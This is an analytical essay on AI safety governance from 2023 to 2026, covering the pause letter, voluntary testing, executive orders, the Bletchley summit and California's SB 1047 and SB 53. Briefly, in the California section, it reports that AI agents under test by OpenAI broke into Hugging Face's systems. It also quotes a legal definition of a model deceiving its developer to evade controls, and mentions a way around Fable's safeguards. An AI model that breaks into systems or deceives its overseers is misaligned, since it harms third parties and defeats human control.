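Between March and November 2023, activists, companies and governments made five well-known attempts to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Nobody planned them as experiments, but they tested some beliefs that strategists had only been able to argue about, such as whether politicians would listen to warnings and whether companies would let outsiders test their models. (The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman that November tested a company's internal controls instead.)

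None of the 2023 governance attempts had a comparison group. They also overlapped, and all followed the release of ChatGPT, which would have drawn politicians' attention to AI anyway. This makes it hard to tell which attempt caused which result, the same problem Popper warned about with changing many institutions at once.

| Attempt in 2023 | Question it helped answer | Answer | Position in late 2026 |
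| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter for a six-month pause (March) | Will the public and politicians listen? | Yes, but no company paused | AI company staff want tools for slowing down later |
| Statement on extinction risk (May) | Will AI company leaders admit the danger? | Yes | Most people agree with it, but few put AI first |
| Companies' promises to the White House (July) | Will companies accept outside testing? | Yes, when they can set the terms | Several give the US government early access |
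| US executive order (October) | How long does executive action last? | Under 15 months in this case | Trump revoked it, then signed a voluntary scheme |
| Bletchley summit and safety institutes (November) | Will rival governments sign the same text, and will new agencies last? | Yes to both | Both institutes still test models, under new names |

### A letter and a one-sentence statement

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no company paused. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), the institute's review a year later, concluded that the companies had if anything sped up.

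Max Tegmark, president of the institute that organised the letter, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, also said he hadn't thought anyone would agree to it (Fortune, 2023). Both may have been telling the truth, but they spoke after companies had ignored the request, when they had a reason to understate what they had hoped for. Rethink Priorities had surveyed the field in late 2022 about which goals deserved funding, but it did not ask how the public would react to a warning.

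The letter did well when judged by the modest goal. On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause, and 69% supported it while 13% opposed it. YouGov first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, which may have raised support. Tegmark credited the letter with prompting hearings in the Senate and making politicians comfortable asking about the subject. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) similarly concluded that the organisers had lost the battle over the pause but helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI.

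In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It was meant to show how widely experts shared the worry. Because it proposed no policy, people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, so opponents could no longer say that only outsiders were worried.

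Most people agree with the statement, but fewer than 1% name AI as the most important political issue, according to AI Impacts' summary of opinion surveys. When a survey lists AI alongside other threats, people worry more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. A politician could therefore ignore the majority without losing many votes.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The commentator Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the wording. The drafters asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote about "pacing" AI rather than pausing it, and did not spell out the worst dangers. Whether or not they had the 2023 letter in mind, they avoided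 the demand that companies had found easiest to refuse.

The 2023 letter also gave critics an argument against later warnings. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause again in June 2026, Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) cited the letter and remarked that "humans are still around". That is weak evidence against the warnings, because three years without a catastrophe were likely even if the danger is real. But Leicht had expected this kind of response in 2024, and called it a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. Advocates' briefings had left some decision-makers with a much more urgent fear of AI-assisted pathogens than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that the models of the time posed limited biological risks, the advocates lost credibility.

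### Companies that agreed to testing

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI voluntarily promised the White House that they would, among other things, share information about risks and let outside experts test their models before release. The Biden administration presented this as a step towards binding rules. Breaking a promise carried no penalty, so a sceptic could reasonably have expected companies to drop any that became inconvenient.

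Testing of AI models held up better than a pessimist would have expected. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the American safety institute early access to their models, and they continued to do so after President Trump took office. Google and others joined them in May 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* called the result "awfully similar" to the arrangements under Biden.

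Some of this testing is substantial. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos model with extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that before the launch, the company, the US government, Britain's institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around those safeguards.

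A company that volunteers for testing can still decide what testers see and whether to release the model. It also benefits, since testers find flaws that its own staff missed. So the promises of 2023 showed that companies would accept help with testing, but not that they would accept a tester with the power to stop them. The September 2026 accord has the same limit.

### An order that lasted less than fifteen months

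President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 is the closest the United States has come to the reporting duty discussed throughout this reference. The order required developers to notify the Commerce Department and share their safety test results if they were training a model with more computing power than any publicly known model had used. Many supporters doubted Congress would do anything significant soon, so they saw the president's existing powers as the quickest route.

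Biden could sign the order quickly, but writing the rules to carry it out took longer. Companies answered some early requests for information, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

The episode therefore shows that executive action can last only until a president who dislikes it takes office. It provides little evidence about whether a reporting duty works, because regular reporting never began. Advocates who wanted to learn from the reports needed the order to survive an election whose date they knew from the start.

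### Whether the order turned Republicans against AI safety

Some people in the field think the order did lasting political damage, because AI safety was a fairly neutral subject until advocates took their proposals to a Democratic administration. Leicht also blames advocates for failing to keep the order from becoming a partisan target.

Green-Lowe considered the Republican opposition weak and attributed it to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject whatever Biden had done. Some Republicans in Congress showed interest in protecting AI whistleblowers in 2025, which is some evidence for this view. But Green-Lowe also thought that going around Congress with an executive order had made it harder to pass the laws that had to follow it. Defenders of the order reply that it brought the regulation of training into mainstream debate.

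Polls from before the order support the claim that the subject had been nonpartisan among voters. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, quoted on plawiuk's blog (2023), 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters were concerned about AI. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (Benton Institute, 2023) describes an August poll in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and the great majority in every political group were concerned about its risks. An organisation that campaigns for regulation commissioned the second poll, so the wording may have favoured that result.

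By the 2024 election, the order had become a partisan issue. Trump campaigned on a promise to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, considers the order's rules for AI and cloud companies small compared with what Trump later did. The repeal is weaker evidence of hostility to AI safety than it looks, because Trump revoked 78 of Biden's executive actions the same day, on subjects from climate to immigration, and might have revoked this one whatever it contained.

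Then in June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary version of the same kind of review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes its structure as closely mirroring Biden's. This counts against the idea that Republicans had become permanently opposed. But the order came soon after Anthropic revealed in April how good Mythos was at hacking, so it shows that a visible danger could overcome the opposition without showing that the opposition had been mild.

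The evidence best supports a limited version of the complaint. Biden's order gave Republicans something to repeal and probably made AI safety less attractive to them for a while, but it did not end their interest in it. Even this limited version is uncertain, because some technology investors who opposed AI regulation also backed Trump in 2024, and they would have argued against regulation without the order.

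In Britain, a Conservative government began work on AI safety in 2023, and Leicht noted that Labour mostly upheld those commitments after winning power in 2024. Such work may last longer when the right begins it. It may also have lasted because the Conservatives had imposed no binding rules on AI developers, which left Labour nothing burdensome to repeal. A comparison with only one country on each side is far too small to separate these explanations.

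### A summit and two institutes

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Tegmark had hoped that politicians would act on existing proposals, such as requiring developers to prove that a system is safe, as drug companies must for new drugs. The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, promised only to cooperate on safe and responsible development. Their agreement showed that rival governments could describe the danger in the same terms, but it did not show that any of them would accept limits on its own companies.

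Even that agreement had faded by February 2025, when France hosted a follow-up summit in Paris and called it the "AI Action Summit". Vice President JD Vance criticised heavy regulation in his speech there, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

The two governments had also announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and these lasted better. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names but kept testing models. Leicht had warned that the American institute was vulnerable because it was tied to Biden's order, so its survival is fairly good evidence that an agency with staff and useful agreements can outlast the policy that created it.

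CAISI has been less successful at gaining the influence that Leicht expected an established institute to have. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special treatment. Despite the experience CAISI had built up since 2023, its parent agency only advises on the design of the process. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained that the administration had done "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts" because it had dismissed the risks, though that is too sweeping given CAISI's testing.

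### Early access returns in 2026

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House invited technology executives to a late-May signing of Trump's AI executive order, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on LessWrong, the only major change was to cut the review period from 90 days to 30. The post describes the order as both a fairly major win for officials who worry about safety and a mistake that would prepare the way for licensing.

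The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model has crossed a threshold of hacking ability that officials set through a classified process. If it has, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, the framework cannot be read as a mandatory licence. Biden's order had required developers to share test results on a wider range of dangers. Trump's order lets officials examine the model itself if the developer agrees, but it focuses on hacking.

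Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this early access had not produced an agreement about whether the model was safe enough.

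Anthropic restored full access at the start of July. It also promised to give the government its future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch on July 8.

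The promises of 2023 left open whether a leading company would withdraw its best model if the government ordered it to. These weeks showed that one will, at least when the order has legal force. They also showed that a framework's voluntary status may mean little once officials have punished one company and asked another for a favour.

But outsiders could not learn what a safe model looks like. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), even the administration did not seem to know what a developer had to do to satisfy it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the action had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of AI than with the model. Officials could have answered both complaints by publishing their criteria. They finished the voluntary framework in August, but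 it was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

### Whether any of it lowered the risk

Nobody knows whether the governance attempts of 2023 made a catastrophe less likely. Companies test their models with governments more than they did then, but the models are far more capable. Testing did not prevent the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, though there might have been more without it.

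The letter and the statement may even have done harm by convincing some investors and governments that AI was too powerful to leave to their rivals. Companies did speed up after the letter, but ChatGPT's popularity gave them strong commercial reasons to do so, which makes their behaviour poor evidence either way.

Some shorter-term signs would be easier to study. If the two institutes published how many serious flaws they found before release and how many the companies then fixed, outsiders could judge whether testing changes the models that reach the public. Knowing how often a bad result delayed a release would help even more. In Fable's case, the government could explain what attack it feared, so experts could check whether other models already made the same attack possible.

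Strategists could also have learned more from 2023 by publishing forecasts before each attempt. If Tegmark had predicted in March that no company would pause but the Senate would hold hearings within a few months, the hearings would have been some evidence that he understood how politicians respond to public warnings. His correct prediction would not have shown that the letter caused the hearings, but it would have given other advocates more reason to trust his next one.

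## California's AI safety bills, 2024 to 2026

Unlike most organisers of the 2023 attempts, California state senator Scott Wiener got a second try at the same thing. His first AI safety bill, SB 1047, ended in a veto in September 2024. His second, SB 53, became law a year later, and an incident at OpenAI tested it the following summer. The public record of both fights is detailed enough to show what changed between the two bills and often why.

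### The bill that failed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, a threshold just above the leading models of 2024. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, publish a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

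Each year from 2026, independent auditors would have checked whether developers were following the rules. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation harmed people or property, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. A new state board would have approved yearly updates to the computing threshold.

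Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Eight Californian members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the local news site Mission Local. Anthropic came to support the bill after Wiener amended it.

Writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, Bailey (2024) set out the opponents' case in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*. He compared holding developers liable for what others do with a model to penalising carmakers for road accidents. He also argued that slowing AI down over hypothetical risks harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a new drug. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*,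 thought the liability was less novel than it sounded, because existing law requires developers to take reasonable care that their products do no harm.

Some opponents predicted that the bill would devastate the industry. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, checked this against the stock market. Prediction markets had given the bill a one-in-three chance of becoming law, so if it had threatened great damage, the veto should have raised AI shares noticeably. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the wider market. This is decent evidence that investors did not expect the bill to cripple large companies, but much weaker evidence about startups and open-source developers, which have no publicly traded shares.

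### Why the governor said no

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used for something risky. He also called for rules based on evidence.

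Astral Codex Ten rejected the first reason. Nobody in the debate had asked for tougher rules on small models, and supporters had limited the bill to large ones to reassure small companies. The blog gave more weight to the influence of Newsom's wealthy allies, such as the investor Ron Conway, who apparently lobbied against the bill. Its account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, who may find it easier to believe that wealthy opponents defeated it than that Newsom was persuaded by an argument.

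The lesson of the veto depended on which of these explanations was right. Wiener needed a better way of selecting models if Newsom meant what he wrote, but a bill that cost the industry less, or stronger allies, if Newsom was listening to investors. Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

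### The expert report and the second bill

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by three academics and policy experts. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Rishi Bommasani, who had argued for strong evidence before strict rules, was one of the main writers. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders evaluate models. It also advised lawmakers to treat simulations, forecasts and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms already observed.

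Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored the first bill, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" in *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The table compares the vetoed bill with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Objection in the first fight |
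| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year | Burden on small companies |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but large companies must publish summaries of their risk assessments | Liability for what others do with a model |
| Shutdown | Required | Dropped | Harm to open-source AI |
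| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped | No settled standards to audit against |
| State board | New board | Dropped | Unclear |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Unclear |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Unclear |

Wiener also kept whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The new maximum penalty is at most a tenth of the maximum for a first serious violation under SB 1047, which would have been at least $10 million (10% of $100 million).

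Li had argued that the shutdown rule would effectively destroy open-source AI, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The final text of SB 1047 already limited the rule to copies under the developer's control, but Wiener dropped it from SB 53 anyway. The objection to audits was that AI safety had no agreed best practices for auditors to apply. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 addressed this by postponing audits until 2030, which would have given auditors time to develop those practices.

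Legislators removed the audit requirement altogether that September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed this among about a dozen changes made to satisfy opponents. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took whistleblower protection away from contractors. The committee noted that dropping audits went against the expert report's emphasis on independent evaluation.

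Newsom's main objection changed the bill least. The computing threshold stayed, and the revenue limit focused the law even more narrowly on big companies. The experts had cautioned against such limits, and business groups quoted the warning in a letter to the legislature, but Newsom signed the bill anyway. Either his complaint about small models had never mattered much to him, or he thought it mattered less for a disclosure law, where poor targeting does less harm than it would in a ban.

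The legislature passed both bills. The Senate's final vote was 30–9 on SB 1047, according to a wiki article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and 29–8 on SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The first test

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. On August 10, an official from that office told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

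Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law defines four kinds of reportable incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in might meet some of these conditions, but that the last would be the hardest to meet. They add that officials often need a report before they can tell whether an incident meets such conditions.

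The July 2025 draft might well have covered it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that version, losing control of a model counted if it damaged property or cost somebody money, and deception counted even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. Legislators narrowed both provisions in September, in the same amendments that removed the audits.

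Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident too. That bill required neither injury nor deception, and it specifically mentioned models acting on their own and failures of a developer's controls. But the incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, and Arnold and Llerena considered a similar condition in SB 53 the hardest to meet. A cautious official could have reached the same conclusion under either bill. SB 1047 also banned the use of dangerous models but exempted reasonable evaluation, and the break-in happened during an evaluation. The bill's rules on safety plans and security would still have applied.

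Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to build up evidence for later regulation. By that standard the law did poorly in its first test, since the public learned about the break-in from the two companies. The outside investigators OpenAI let in looked at only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities weeks earlier, and they agreed not to examine how well it had responded. The law may have produced other evidence that outsiders can't see, because large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

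Bauer-Kahan also said it was "no secret" that none of the leading companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Lawmakers could therefore have learned that the definition was narrow before the break-in, by comparing the two drafts. The break-in did change who was willing to widen it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to strengthen SB 53, with the Speaker of the Assembly as co-author. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expected the bill to pass in roughly its original form.

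### How Leicht's predictions turned out

In *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, Leicht predicted four kinds of lasting political damage, and these predictions can be checked against what happened.

Leicht expected politicians elsewhere to use the veto as an excuse to do nothing, since even California had found a modest safety bill too strict. But within a year of the veto, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which gave companies 72 hours to report incidents and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The alarm over AI hacking in 2026 can't explain all of this legislation, because New York's legislature and Newsom had both acted in 2025.

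Leicht also thought that computing thresholds had become "politically damaged goods", since Newsom had singled them out. A year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold, so this prediction was clearly wrong. A third prediction was that foreign governments would doubt California's willingness to help enforce their rules. This is hard to check because officials rarely voice such doubts in public.

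Leicht's warning about polarisation and better-organised opponents proved more accurate. In 2025, trade associations were ready with detailed objections, and SB 53 lost its audits and most of its penalties before it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. So Leicht was wrong if the prediction meant that no safety law would pass, but fairly close if it meant that passing one would require more concessions. Leicht did not conclude that trying had been a mistake.

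Other states did copy California, but the copying had a disadvantage Leicht had not foreseen. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the break-in probably fell outside all three laws. If New York had written its own definition, events in the summer of 2026 could have shown which definition worked better.

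### What the veto taught and what it cost

There is a fairly strong case that SB 53 built on lessons from the failure of SB 1047. Within weeks of the veto, the policy writer Dean Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection. Kohler and Klaus recommended keeping a mandatory minimum of transparency. SB 53 did roughly what they proposed. Anthropic wrote to the legislature that its support for SB 53 followed "careful consideration of the lessons learned" from SB 1047, and praised the new bill for relying on disclosure instead of technical mandates.

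Astral Codex Ten had doubted that more concessions would help, since companies had ignored the earlier ones. It was partly right, because OpenAI and several trade groups also opposed the second bill. But the concessions didn't have to win over every company once Newsom was willing to sign.

It is less certain how much of this required a failed bill. Opponents had attacked the liability and shutdown rules months before the veto, so Wiener could have dropped them in 2024, but he could not easily have known what Newsom would accept. The veto also led directly to the expert report, which gave Newsom a reason to support a second bill without admitting that he had been wrong about the first.

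Others think the lesson was not worth the delay. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years". The delay was closer to one year for rules in both bills, such as published safety plans, because Newsom could have signed them in 2024 and signed them in 2025. Mandatory audits have been delayed by more than two years so far. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, argued that the state could have started on audits and on preventing this kind of incident. That is plausible, although the first yearly audits would not have been due until 2026 and might not have been finished by the summer.

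A third view is that SB 53 was too weak. Its drafters may still have learned from their failure, but they may have learned to pass a bill by giving up the parts that would have made it useful. Nobody has shown, however, that Newsom insisted on the September 2025 cuts to the incident definition. If he would have signed the July draft, the drafters gave up more than they needed to.

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still thought Congress should regulate AI instead. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Opponents of SB 1047 can also point out that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and that both companies disclosed it within days of each other, though no law required them to.

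They also described the models of 2024 fairly accurately when they called the danger hypothetical, but they were wrong about how long that would last. An Anthropic manager testified at the August hearing that two years earlier the company's model had scored close to zero on its cybersecurity tests, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). During the SB 1047 debate, Anthropic had warned that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and the early part of that range turned out to be about right for hacking ability.

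Nobody can know what would have happened if Newsom had signed SB 1047. An auditor might have noticed the early warning signs at OpenAI, or might have spent the first year arguing about what to inspect. Other states might have copied the stronger law, or its opponents might have persuaded Congress to override it. Nor can anyone know what would have happened if Wiener had never introduced the bill. There might have been no expert report and no SB 53, or he might have started with a modest transparency bill and got it signed a year sooner.

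California's first annual summary of incident reports under SB 53, due by January 1, 2027, should make some facts about the law easier to establish. If the summary contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether companies had nothing to report, broke the law by not reporting, or had more incidents like OpenAI's that fell outside the law's definition.

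## What failed early attempts cost

Wiener got a second try a year after SB 1047's veto, so the failure mostly meant a delay and a weaker law. People who urge caution worry about failures that make later, possibly better attempts harder or impossible, including attempts by other people. Option cost is the value lost in this way.

The idea comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will value it. Building can't be undone, so preserving the land for now keeps both options open. Arrow and Fisher showed that this counts against building now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk and even if building looks slightly better on current estimates.

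Suppose a law is worth 100 units, and advocates have a 20% chance of passing it this year or a 40% chance in three years if nobody has tried before. Waiting is worth 40 units. If a failure does no damage, trying now and again in three years is worth 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 52 units. If a failure cuts the later chance to 15%, trying twice is worth only 20 + 0.8 × 15 = 32 units. The option cost is the 20-unit difference, and the advocates should wait because 32 is less than 40. They should try now only if a failure would leave the later chance above 25%.

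Unlike Arrow and Fisher's landowner, who learns by waiting, advocates learn some things only by trying. If they learned enough from the first failure to raise their later chance of success to 50%, the two attempts would be worth 60 units. The dispute is therefore about whether the lessons of a failure usually raise advocates' later chances more than the failure itself lowers them.

### Four risks of talking to policymakers

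Asya Bergal, who headed the Long-Term Future Fund, explained in a reply to *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* why she set a high bar for projects that deal with policymakers. She feared that they might:

- push for harmful policies
- make an important issue partisan
- leave officials thinking that people who care about the long-term future are unrealistic or incompetent
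- take up the space, so that later groups feel they have to work with the existing project

Another commenter, who had dealt with several funders, thought the funders overrated these risks. The commenter argued that lobbyists, officials, journalists and think tanks all try to shape any new law, so a newcomer's bad idea is unlikely to survive. Bergal agreed that most grants were very unlikely to lead to a harmful policy. But this competition for influence mainly removes what organised interests dislike. In California, it removed the audits from SB 53. It might also let through a harmful policy that companies wanted, such as subsidies that speed up AI development.

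The commenter also thought a bad impression was easy to avoid, because people who put officials off don't get far enough to do much harm. Bergal disagreed, saying that people who want to meet policymakers often succeed, and that the policymakers form an opinion of them whether or not the proposal goes anywhere. Green-Lowe later argued that ordinary politeness is enough to avoid doing harm, and that about four hours of training stops most people from sounding partisan.

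On taking up the space, the commenter pointed out that lawmakers already hear from a huge number of groups. Bergal worried more that other people with long-term concerns might think the space was taken or feel awkward about competing, which she had seen happen to other projects. This seems a serious risk in a field with only a few dozen full-time advocates.

More broadly, the commenter complained that funders almost never assess the risk of *not* acting, such as who will get the policymaker's attention instead. Bergal answered that the fund had limited time, and that none of the rejected projects she remembered had seemed to have a huge upside, because their policy proposals weren't very good. Doubts about the benefits therefore mattered at least as much in those rejections as fear of harm.

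### Warnings, burdens and lasting opponents

Leicht was more concerned with campaigns for binding laws. Policy groups usually say that a particular danger is unlikely but worth preparing for. The qualification gets lost in short meetings and press coverage, and officials remember the disaster, so careful wording only partly protects these groups from later accusations of crying wolf.

Safety laws also impose burdens before they bring benefits, as Leicht warned, but most of those burdens fall on companies, and voters may not mind them. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. This suggests that burdening AI companies is not unpopular in itself, though it doesn't show that voters support safety laws.

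The opponents may also stay organised. Most of SB 1047's vocal critics kept opposing it after Wiener made substantial concessions. Allies can be a liability too. When the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill, critics could portray it as an attempt to protect jobs from AI. When advocates backed testing rules that suited the leading AI developers, other critics accused them of helping those companies capture their regulators.

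Green-Lowe replied that opposition arrives whenever a serious bill does, so delay can't prevent it. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, most of whom would have had jobs without any AI safety campaign. A bill takes months to become law, while a public relations firm needs only a couple of weeks to plan and launch a campaign against it. Because the opposition appears after the bill, the bill seems to have caused it. If advocates had stayed silent, critics could have asked why people who feared a catastrophe had never proposed a law.

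This is a good answer to anyone who hopes for a first fight without opponents. The second fight may still be harder, since trade associations had detailed objections ready for SB 53. But opponents can also grow stronger while advocates wait. AI companies, for example, have become much richer since 2024.

### GPT-2: an early warning

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that generated unusually convincing text, but released only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and described this process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

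OpenAI lost some credibility by withholding GPT-2. Some researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Withholding the model also gave limited protection, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. CSET describes an independent researcher who announced plans to publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI.

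OpenAI did learn from the delay. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of the model on a ten-point scale. The medium version scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a widely used detector might need to catch 99.9% or more. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, although it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

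Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI completed its plan so that the field would have a full test case. Jack Clark, then its policy director, said that AI researchers would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that without them "you have to generate [your own] evidence".

The damage doesn't seem to have lasted. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute copied the staged approach, but most companies later preferred to test models, add safeguards and then release them. In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, as Mythos had produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two for an earlier model. The software developer Simon Willison said that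 calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected that the caution was warranted this time.

Two months later, Anthropic released a version with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus mocked the earlier panic and pointed out that the world had not ended. Even a well-supported warning can look like a false alarm afterwards, particularly if precautions prevented some of the harm.

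### Flynn: a run for Congress

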